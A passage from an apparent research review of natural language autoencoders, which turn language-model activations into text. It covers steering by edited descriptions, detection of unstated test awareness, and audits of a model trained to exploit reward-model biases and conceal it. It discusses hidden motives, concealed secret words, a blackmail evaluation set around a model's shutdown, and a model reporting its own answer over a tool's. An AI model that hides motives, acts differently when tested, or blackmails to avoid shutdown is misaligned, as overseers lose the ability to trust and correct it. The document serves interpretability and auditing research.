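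Round-trip training gives little help here. It can reward a description of the trigger only if the training text contains the trigger and the verbalizer happens to write something that distinguishes those activations. If one activation in a million contains the trigger, omitting it from the description barely lowers the average score. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines a related problem in finetuned oracles, which can have blind spots for particular concepts. It separates the question of whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words.

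The layer an NLA reads also affects what its descriptions can contain. Šekrst and Geld object that each Claude NLA reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and does not cover information at other depths. In the audit of the misaligned model, descriptions from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned that the model's habits exploited known biases in its reward model (the model that scores answers during training). Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often named individual biases but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor using only those NLAs would have missed what connected the habits. This fits earlier work that had found features for reward-model bias near the middle but not in later layers.

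The description omits the activation's length by design, because training rescales every activation to length 1. Length can affect what the model does next, because each later block adds its output to the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns an activation of length 10 by about 6 degrees and one of length 2 by about 27. The same later computation can therefore have different effects on two activations that point in the same direction, even though an NLA would describe them identically, apart from random variation in its wording.

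One could measure omissions by training the same probe on the original activations and on their reconstructions. If the probe can identify the language of a text from *h* but not from *ĥ*, that information was lost in the round trip. A probe trained on the remainder, *h* − *ĥ*, might show what kinds of information are lost most often.

### Controls that separate the sources

The easiest control is to swap activations between texts and see whether the output changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests a related method, which ranks candidate concepts, by keeping the candidates fixed, swapping the model's state and checking that the ranking changes. Chalnev's retrieval test is a similar control for round-trip systems, as is Anthropic's comparison of correct and randomised descriptions when setting the scale of the input. Random vectors would show what a verbalizer writes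 when its input carries no information, and so how often a phrase like "safety evaluation" appears by default. But they may be so unlike real activations that the output is meaningless.

Swapping in an activation from another text shows that a description depends on the vector. It can't show whether the verbalizer read a claim from the activation or inferred it, because the new activation also carries clues about its own text. A better comparison keeps the text the same and changes the model. The model copies that hide "moon" and "ship" could be given the same neutral prompt, and any consistent difference between the descriptions of their activations would have to come from what the copies had learned.

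A text-only control measures how much a language model could have said without the activation. Li and colleagues ran this control for question answering. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges not running one, though a monitor reading only the transcript could in principle have solved its tests. For an NLA, Claude's warm-start guesses are a natural baseline. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that if the descriptions depended entirely on Claude guessing well, one could discard the NLA and use Claude. Matching the text-only model wouldn't prove that the verbalizer was guessing, but a claim that could have been made from the transcript alone is weak evidence about the target model.

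Using a verbalizer built from a different model would help separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target model's. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Ministral scored between 0% and 20% on the six sets of questions, while Llama scored between 41% and 84% when reading its own activations. They acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate, so the low scores don't show how much of Llama's success came from its own knowledge. Their reversed design, in which the verbalizer knows facts that the target model doesn't, is more informative, but nobody appears to have run it on a verbalizer trained by round-trip reconstruction.

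It also seems that nobody has tried removing a fact from an activation before describing it. If a probe finds that a unit vector *u* carries the fact, one can subtract that component:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). In Rosa's problem, researchers would remove the direction for "9 apples remain" and leave the ones for 12 and 3. They would then train a new probe to check that no other copy of the 9 is left, and confirm that the descriptions still mention apples and boxes. If the descriptions no longer include "nine", the verbalizer was probably reading it from the activation, but if they still do, it is probably doing the subtraction itself.

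Bazzani and Mossing's test injects a concept into the activation instead of removing one. Nothing in the source text suggests the concept, so a verbalizer that mentions it has probably read it from the activation. But the source of a claim is easiest to identify when the concept is unrelated to the text. It is harder to identify when the claim follows naturally from the text, and then only removing the concept from the activation would show whether the verbalizer still needs the activation to make the claim.

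## Whether editing a description changes the model as the words say

Removing a fact from an activation and reading the new description tests the verbalizer. The opposite experiment is to edit the description, turn it back into an activation, and observe what the target model does. If a description attributes a plan to the model, editing the plan in the text should change what the model writes.

Interpretability researchers had long tested explanations by intervening on a model. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this approach with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature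 had played some other role, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

Šekrst and Geld value this test because the result comes from the model's behaviour, not from the explanation. They accept its limits. The features belonged to a replacement network trained to imitate the original model, although the changed answer came from the original. Each graph also takes a lot of human work. Editing a sentence is much easier, but it would have to meet the same standard.

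### From an edited sentence to a vector

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a description *z*, edit it to get *z*′, and give both to the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions is the edit direction:

Δ = AR(*z*′) − AR(*z*)

They then add this direction to the real activation *h* while the target model runs:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives the direction a length of 1, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation's. If *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, and Δ is (0, 0.2), then α = 0.5 adds (0, 2.5) and gives (3, 6.5). Adding to the real activation keeps information that the description omitted, and errors common to both reconstructions cancel in Δ. But the rescaling discards the size of Δ, so the added vector has the same length whether the edit changed the reconstruction a little or a lot.

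The first test used a rhyming couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, but they also included invented details, such as a request to fix a poem. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and added the resulting vector only at the line break.

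When α was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at only about half. Fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because many became partly incoherent, such as one that compared the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not be reconstructed well.

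They also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, rescaled to the original activation's length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

Because replacement failed on Opus, the steering result there is harder to interpret. Replacement may have failed because it loses whatever the reconstruction missed. It also applies the edit only at its natural size, while steering can exaggerate it. For instance, if the two reconstructions had length 1 and a cosine of 0.95, they would be 0.32 apart, and steering at α = 0.5 would push the activation about 1.6 times as far in the direction of the edit. Steering may therefore have introduced a mouse without showing that this activation normally controls the rhyme. The Haiku result is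 better evidence, because the replacement vector had to provide everything that the later layers needed from that position.

### Changing a reward into a penalty

In the rhyme experiment, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed a second experiment in which the edit doesn't name the desired output. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without the formula, but when the formula is included it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward.

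The descriptions mentioned the reward most clearly at the last character of the formula's closing tag. The researchers edited descriptions to say that even numbers are penalized instead of rewarded, averaged the edit direction over five descriptions, and added the average at that token only. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The share of odd numbers rose more than with a random vector, and the model still answered with a number every time.

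The random vector is an important control because the behaviour is fragile. Small details of the prompt, the size of the reward, and even numerical differences in the computation can change whether Opus answers with an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the experiment doesn't seem to reproduce on the public API.

They conclude that the description captures what the model believes about the situation before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the added vector much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a particular output.

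The vector might also have only weakened the reward information. The user asked for an odd number, and Opus gives one without the formula, so cancelling the reward would produce the same result as adding a penalty. Asking for an even number would distinguish these explanations, because the model should still give an even number if the vector only cancels the reward, but should tend to give an odd one, against the user's request, if the vector represents a penalty on even numbers.

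### Steering a chain of reasoning

Vitenko used description edits to control how much Qwen3-1.7B checks its own work. The model writes out its reasoning before answering and often starts a paragraph with "Wait" or another expression of doubt. The verbalizer's descriptions usually end with a paragraph predicting the next text. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed text predicting either another step in the solution (the "continue" edit) or a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that" (the "doubt" edit).

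The first test used 200 correct solutions. In each, Vitenko chose one paragraph break before an ordinary step and one before "Wait", applied a single edit with α = 0.25, and let the model write 60 more tokens. The table shows how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

| Added at the break | Before "Wait" | Before an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector | 94.1% | 6.5% |
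| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |

Both edits changed the model as their wording suggests, and the random vector did not. The effects were moderate, since the model still expressed doubt in about three quarters of cases after the continue edit. Vitenko kept α small because larger values suppressed doubt even with the control edits, so the test could no longer show that the edit's meaning mattered.

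To steer a whole solution, Vitenko averaged the continue-edit directions from 35 paragraph breaks in one solution. VERS adds this average, called *N*, at paragraph breaks in the reasoning after the first 256 tokens, with α = 1, which gives the added vector the same norm as the activation. On the full GSM8K test of school math problems, *N* reduced the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

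We can learn little about NLAs from such a result unless the direction does better than one built without them. Vitenko therefore built a comparison direction, *D*, from 297 correct solutions by subtracting the average activation before "Wait" from the average activation before an ordinary step. The next table compares both directions with an instruction to solve concisely and with three random vectors. The GSM8K column covers the 997 test questions that the model reliably solves, and MATH-500 is a harder set. Negative savings mean longer answers.

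| Method | GSM8K: tokens saved | GSM8K: accuracy change | MATH-500: tokens saved | MATH-500: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, from edited descriptions | 42.9% | −0.78 points | 31.3% | −3.05 points |
| *D*, without the NLA | 26.8% | −0.30 points | 20.1% | −1.45 points |
| Instruction to be concise | 37.0% | −0.55 points | 23.9% | −1.75 points |
| Random vectors | −18.9% to 0% | −0.2 to +0.1 points | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0 to +0.35 points |

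*N* saves more tokens than *D* but also loses more accuracy. Vitenko chose the strength of each direction separately on practice questions, which gave *D* half the strength of *N*, so the table compares different strengths as well as different directions. In an earlier test on 150 questions, with α = 1 for both, the two directions removed 90% and 91% of doubtful paragraphs, but *N* shortened the median reasoning by 55% and *D* by 27%.

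*N* therefore does more than suppress doubt, and the wording of the edit may partly explain why. The continue text includes the example "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows," which could push the model towards finishing as well as away from checking. *N* can also have effects that the text doesn't suggest. On competition problems, it lowered the model's accuracy by 7 points, and 37% of the solutions switched into Chinese.

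The doubt edit worked at single paragraph breaks, but when it was averaged over the same 35 places and applied as a general direction at three strengths, it produced no clear change in the number of doubtful paragraphs. Reversing *N* at α = 0.25, by contrast, raised the average number of doubtful paragraphs per solution from 28.7 to 53.2. All 35 places came just before the model expressed doubt, so the activations may already have contained most of what the doubt edit was meant to add.

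With a fitted linear map, *N* also worked in larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, where it saved 30% to 35% of tokens on another set of mathematics questions. In the two models where Vitenko also built *D* from the model's own activations, *D* saved about 26%. The NLA behind *N* has an FVE of only about 0.30 on reasoning text, so these useful steering results don't require an accurate NLA.

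### Changing the activation and reading the description

If words and activations correspond, a known change to an activation should also produce the expected change in its description. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq". They recorded the activation for each word and calculated

*h*(Greece) + *h*(Baghdad) − *h*(Athens)

If differences between activations behave like differences in meaning, the description of the result should mention Iraq. The researchers tried 30,176 combinations on the four NLAs Anthropic released. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions mentioned the target word, depending on the model, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

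The verbalizer might have named Iraq simply because it associates Iraq with Baghdad. To check, the researchers kept only the analogies in which descriptions of the third word's activation alone never mentioned the target. Descriptions of the combined vector still named the target 77% to 82% of the time. Among descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words, 91% to 95% named the target.

These controls rule out association with one word, but the verbalizer could still have worked out the answer without writing the intermediate steps. A language model that knows geography could infer the answer from a vector that represents "Baghdad" and "country". The experiment does show that the verbalizer responds to the signs in the arithmetic, even though it never saw combined vectors in training. The experiment works only where the activation carries the word. At the token that names the next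 speaker in the chat template, the descriptions almost never contained any of the four words.

The same group then used finetuning as the intervention. They took 20 copies of each model, each finetuned to conceal a different secret word, and described the difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same neutral prompts. This is close to a control that keeps the text fixed and changes only the model. Activations at tokens before the user's message can't contain any hint from the conversation, yet for most copies the descriptions at some of these tokens included the secret word.

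Some of these successes were spurious, because the descriptions often mentioned "book", and less often "song", regardless of which word the copy was hiding. Most of the other words appeared considerably more often in descriptions of the copy hiding them than in descriptions of other copies, so those descriptions did reflect what the copy had learned.

Rewarding the verbalizer for naming the secret word in six training copies also made it name the correct word more often in seven copies it had not seen. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions naming the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

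Broader changes were harder to identify. Three further copies of Qwen2.5-7B were finetuned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which can make a model misbehave more generally. An AI agent tried to work out from the descriptions what had changed, and was graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 using the NLA, 3.18 using an activation oracle, and 3.55 using the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler ways of reading and steering with activation differences. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions tended to begin with the genre and format of the text, and the agent treated these recurring labels as the main finding.

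All these experiments use an NLA on vectors or models it was not trained for. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well the NLA reconstructs activations from the finetuned copies. The table gives averages over the 20 secret-word copies of each model. The last column shows how far finetuning moved the activations on prompts about the secret, where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts.

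| Original model | FVE change, neutral prompts | FVE change, prompts about the secret | Movement of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 | 0.72 |

The small losses on the Gemma models were not statistically significant. Llama lost much more, but it started with the highest FVE of the four, and its FVE was still comparable to the original Qwen model's afterward. The movement of the activations explains only part of this larger loss, because Llama's NLA also lost more FVE than the others for the same amount of movement. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, changed so much that the original NLA no longer worked on it.

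### What a successful edit proves

The steering vector depends only on the two texts. Suppose one direction represents a plan to write "rabbit", another represents a plan to write "mouse", and a third represents everything else. The edit direction is (−0.71, 0.71, 0). If the real activation is (0, 0, 1), it contains no plan to write "rabbit", so the original description was wrong. Steering with α = 0.5 still gives (−0.35, 0.35, 1), which pushes the model towards "mouse" as much as if the description had been right.

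Šekrst and Geld make the same objection without the arithmetic. They argue that a successful edit shows that the changed word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, but not that the original state had the role the description gave it. Some systems even turn instructions directly into steering vectors. One of them is HyperSteer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name as the closest precedent for their reconstructor, and it doesn't need a description of an existing activation.

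But an edit can reveal a swap in word meanings that reconstruction error can't. If the verbalizer and reconstructor have swapped "bus" and "train", the reconstruction can still be accurate, but changing "bus" to "train" in the description would push the target model towards buses. When changing "rabbit" to "mouse" shifts the model's output to mice, the reconstructor must be using "mouse" in roughly its ordinary sense, at least in that context.

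To conclude that the original claim was true, one also needs evidence that the real activation lies on the "rabbit" side of the edit. A simple check is whether *h* is closer to AR(*z*) than to AR(*z*′). Earlier tests showed that reversing a specific claim often changes the reconstruction error very little, so this evidence is usually weak even where steering works.

VERS gives another reason to doubt that the original descriptions contribute much to the steering. Directions built from different solutions and different paragraph breaks had cosines of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another, while five paraphrases of the continue text gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.754. The directions therefore depended more on Vitenko's wording than on which activations the verbalizer described. Vitenko acknowledges that he has not tested whether the verbalizer is needed, and proposes giving the reconstructor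 handwritten texts about checking and continuing instead.

The best evidence from VERS that the descriptions were accurate came from comparing them with the model's next paragraph, not from steering. Before a paragraph that began with "Wait", 43.6% of the descriptions contained that word, compared with 1.7% before an ordinary paragraph. The verbalizer was not given the next paragraph, so its descriptions reflected something about what the model was going to do. The verbalizer might have inferred this from information in the activation about the preceding text, such as that the model had just reached an answer.

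Vitenko partly tested this by having the 1.7B model and a larger one read the same text, with fitted maps that let the same NLA describe both. Differences in how likely the two models were to express doubt next correlated only weakly with differences in their descriptions (0.07 to 0.19). For the 8B model, comparing the activations directly along *N* gave a correlation of 0.38. The descriptions therefore mostly described the text and contained a little information specific to the model.

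A better experiment would compare a true claim with a false one in the same description. Haiku 3.5 would be a good subject because researchers have already located the layer where it plans this rhyme. The experiment could start with a description that correctly mentions "rabbit" and add a false claim that the model is also considering a rhyme it almost never writes. Changing each claim to "mouse" and steering with the same α would show whether success depends on whether the edited claim is true. If both edits produced "mouse" equally often, successful steering would be no evidence that a description was right.

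The researchers could then remove each claim instead of replacing it. They would get a direction *u* for the claim from the difference between the reconstructor's outputs for the description with and without it. After subtracting the average activation from *h*, they would remove only the component along *u*. In the example above, the activation (0, 0, 1) would not change, because it has no "rabbit" component, while (0.5, 0, 0.87) would become (0, 0, 0.87). Removing a claim should therefore change the rhyme if the claim is true and have little effect if it is false. Unlike steering with a fixed strength, this test depends on what the activation originally contained.

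## Whether the descriptions help people investigate a model

An auditor can use a description without trusting it if the description points to a cause that another method can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked this way when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Two of their cases show fairly clearly what the description contributed and what the other method confirmed.

### Two leads from the Opus 4.6 audit

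The first is the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", which might otherwise have explained the switch. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also searched the descriptions for the names of languages and found the same early references in five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language.

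The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. From this, the researchers guessed that some finetuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, since a model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's native language from clues. They later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without them would have been a stronger test of whether they caused it to switch languages.

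In the other case, a rigged tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported its own answer of 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An auditor might suspect concealment because the system prompt said tool outputs were hidden from the user, though it also told the model to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that the model had instead reused an answer it already had. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

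The researchers checked their explanation with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends with 91" features contributed more strongly. The graph supports the researchers' account of where the number came from, but it doesn't test their reading of the remarks about deception, which depends on where those remarks appeared.

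Researchers may not have needed the descriptions to find these causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) wrote short accounts of four behaviours from the NLA paper, leaving out the causes. They then asked two older Claude models, whose training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, for their top five hypotheses. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three guesses, in ten attempts per model. In the last row, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a problem even though its working always led to the right one.

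| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | Replies left untranslated in the training data | 10 | 6 |
| Ignored tool result | The model had already computed the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Rhyme in a couplet | The model plans the rhyme a line ahead | 8 | 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | The model had memorised a wrong label | 10 | 10 |

Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote these accounts, so they may have unintentionally picked out the relevant details. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected a memorised label before they ran the NLA on the repeated wrong answer, so in that case the description supported an idea they already had.

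An auditor with a list of plausible guesses still has several causes to test. In the Russian case, the descriptions narrowed the search by showing that the model had inferred something about the user before it reached the obvious cue. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, and they conclude that the skill worth improving is identifying the right one.

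### Suspicion that a model does not state

Safety tests are only informative if the model would behave the same way outside them. One of Anthropic's tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its stated reasoning never mentioned a test, but one of the descriptions of its internal representations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

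Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for changes that should strengthen or weaken the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grader model then marked the descriptions that referred to a test. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions was marked. A separate grader checked whether the model had stated any suspicion itself.

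The main difficulty was separating references to a test from remarks about the type of task. For instance, "Consistent with swebench task format" counts as awareness, but a remark about methodically analysing code does not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

That agreement alone does not make the count reliable, because errors accumulate over 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of them, and the errors were independent, it would flag 39% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The researchers therefore needed to know how often the procedure flags ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic reports a rate under 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

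The rates on evaluations were often much higher. Of 16 evaluations (seven of alignment and nine of capabilities), 10 had a rate above 5%, and in seven of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on an evaluation of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The background rate comes from only 50 Claude Code transcripts, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The rate on SWE-bench Verified is clearly different from that background, but rates just above 5% are not.

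The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. In a second manipulation, they added a steering vector to the model's activations at every layer. They built the vector by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a matching prompt that told the model it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the rate and steering away from it lowered the rate. The six included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two multiple-choice tests on which the model never said it suspected it was being tested.

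They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they object that nothing here shows that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks would respond to the same manipulations in the same way.

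This is a serious objection for SWE-bench, since a description can be counted as showing awareness merely because it mentions the format. A conversation's topic can have the same effect. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, where a mention of evaluation doesn't show whether the model thought it was being evaluated. As noted earlier, the verbalizer may also recognise a benchmark itself from the text it recovers.

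The steering results are harder to attribute to format, because steering doesn't change the prompt. But the vector might represent artificiality in general as well as the idea of a test. And when the researchers steered towards awareness, they added the vector at the layer the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may only have been describing what they had added. The drop under negative steering is more informative, because it suggests the original descriptions depended on something already in the activations.

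A better experiment would change the model's reason for suspecting a test while keeping the format fixed. Researchers could present the same exam question twice, once alone and once after a message in which a student explains that she is revising with old exam papers. With the message added, the state should weaken if it represents a belief about being tested, but barely change if it tracks exam format. This would rule out only the simplest form of the objection, because the message also makes the whole prompt look less artificial.

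Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure is useful for comparisons. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 26% of the time, or that it was 26% sure. The rate also depends on how many tokens they sample. If each description has the same independent chance of being marked, a rate of 26% with 50 tokens means that only 0.6% of descriptions are marked, and sampling 100 tokens would have given a rate of 45%.

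The blackmail test is the exception to the general pattern. It was the only evaluation where the model stated its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA flagged suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model stated it. Sampling partly explains this. If a suspicion were visible at 20 tokens in a response of 4,000, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But the researchers also found that descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it, even though the model's written statement is the closest thing in the study to a known answer. A low rate of flagged transcripts is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a situation is real.

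### A model with a planted motive

If a model has been deliberately trained to behave in a certain way, researchers know what an investigation of it should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had built for an earlier auditing game. Its training included invented documents about a paper, supposedly from an Oxford research group, that listed 52 preferences said to be shared by all reward models. These included preferences for recipes that include chocolate and against telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

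The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. The auditor could talk to the altered Haiku and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It then wrote a report on the behaviours it had found and their underlying cause. To win, it had to establish in the report that the altered Haiku knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, and not just that it had a habit involving chocolate.

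Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a fixed set of rules. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until its grades agreed with theirs. They also added a clause crediting evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it compared with evidence from the training data. The change is reasonable for a contest about what a model knows, but it helps the auditors whose tools produce that kind of evidence.

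Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditing agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, used the NLA to describe the activations across the response, and found descriptions that labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The label appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

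Neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the invented documents. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs helped in this game only when their training data included those documents, which suggested that an SAE might do little more than search for incriminating text. In the new experiment, the SAE revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

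The NLA also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. Auditors with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than auditors with all the data, who mostly looked in the later stages of training. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause.

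A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit, but an auditor can try more than once. At 13%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. However, the failed attempts would produce reports naming other causes. In the game, a grader knows which report is right, but an auditor of a production model would have to test each one.

The verbalizer may have drawn its answer from its own weights, which were copied from the altered Haiku and already held what that model had learned from the invented documents. The verbalizer sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out this hidden knowledge.

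This may be acceptable for an audit. The goal was to find out what information the altered model contains, and a copy of its weights contains the same information. An auditor of a production model could also start the verbalizer from that model. But a verbalizer made this way gives only weak evidence, when it describes one activation, that the model was representing reward models at that moment. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still wrote about reward-model bias, the content would be coming from the verbalizer's weights. They could also give the altered model's activations to a verbalizer made from the ordinary Haiku. Any mention of the Oxford study would then have to come from the activations.

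The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer was likely to reveal the motive. An auditor looking for an unknown motive wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might have to train several NLAs.

### Predicting what changes a behaviour

A planted motive is easier to notice than most causes of behaviour because narrow finetuning tends to leave traces that don't belong in the conversation. If the descriptions keep mentioning reward models when the conversation is about a chocolate omelette, an auditor can see that something is odd. Most questions about a deployed model are about behaviour that nobody planted, which is usually caused by some feature of the prompt.

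Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NLA paper, built a system called CHIVE to study such cases. It runs a model on real conversations, 30 times per prompt, and has Claude Opus 4.6 pick out surprising behaviour. Opus then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a random-number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Gemma had evidently relied on the names without following the arithmetic.

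Each experiment yields a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript and the claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can first call an interpretability tool up to five times, and each call to the NLA returns descriptions for up to 32 tokens. The researchers compare its performance with and without the tool to measure how much the tool helps beyond the transcript alone.

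The researchers measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how much each tool changed this score on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, for different numbers of calls and tokens per call.

| Tool | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | −0.012 to −0.006 |
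| Activation oracle | −0.005 to −0.001 |
| Sparse autoencoder | −0.005 to +0.004 |

Every 95% interval included zero, so none of the tools measurably improved or worsened the predictions. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Opus could have chosen uninformative tokens, so the researchers also gave it the descriptions of every token in short transcripts, but that didn't help. An overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either.

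The tools' output changed Opus's predictions, so Opus was not simply ignoring it. Sometimes the output revealed something useful, such as a memorised association, but in other cases it left out the relevant information or misled Opus, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

The content of the descriptions partly explains this. For nearly every claim, the tools' output mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But among the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The transcript already shows that Gemma's script contains inputs called "max" and "min" and that Gemma got the range wrong, so a description that mentions both adds little unless it connects them.

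It isn't clear whether a better NLA would help. For Gemma, the researchers used the released NLA, and Lek and colleagues found that about three quarters of its checkable claims fail a comparison with the source. A more accurate NLA might mislead the predictor less often. But SAEs didn't help either, even though they don't write free-form text that could include invented details. Karvonen and colleagues consider it possible that the activations at single tokens don't contain the causal relation, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. The activations may also contain the relation without current tools being able to extract it.

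In CHIVE, the predictor may read activations but not change them, because an intervention would come too close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict. The study therefore does not show whether edited NLA descriptions are useful for testing causal claims.

Karvonen and colleagues recognise that the predictions are useless in themselves, because anybody who can run the model could edit the prompt and look at the result. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Opus fees. They intend the test as a stand-in for cases with no such shortcut, such as deciding whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. In the blackmail transcript, a description suggests that Opus 4.6 found the scenario artificial. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would otherwise have blackmailed Kyle, and CHIVE gives some reason to doubt that more descriptions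 would settle the matter.

### Cost and cheaper tools

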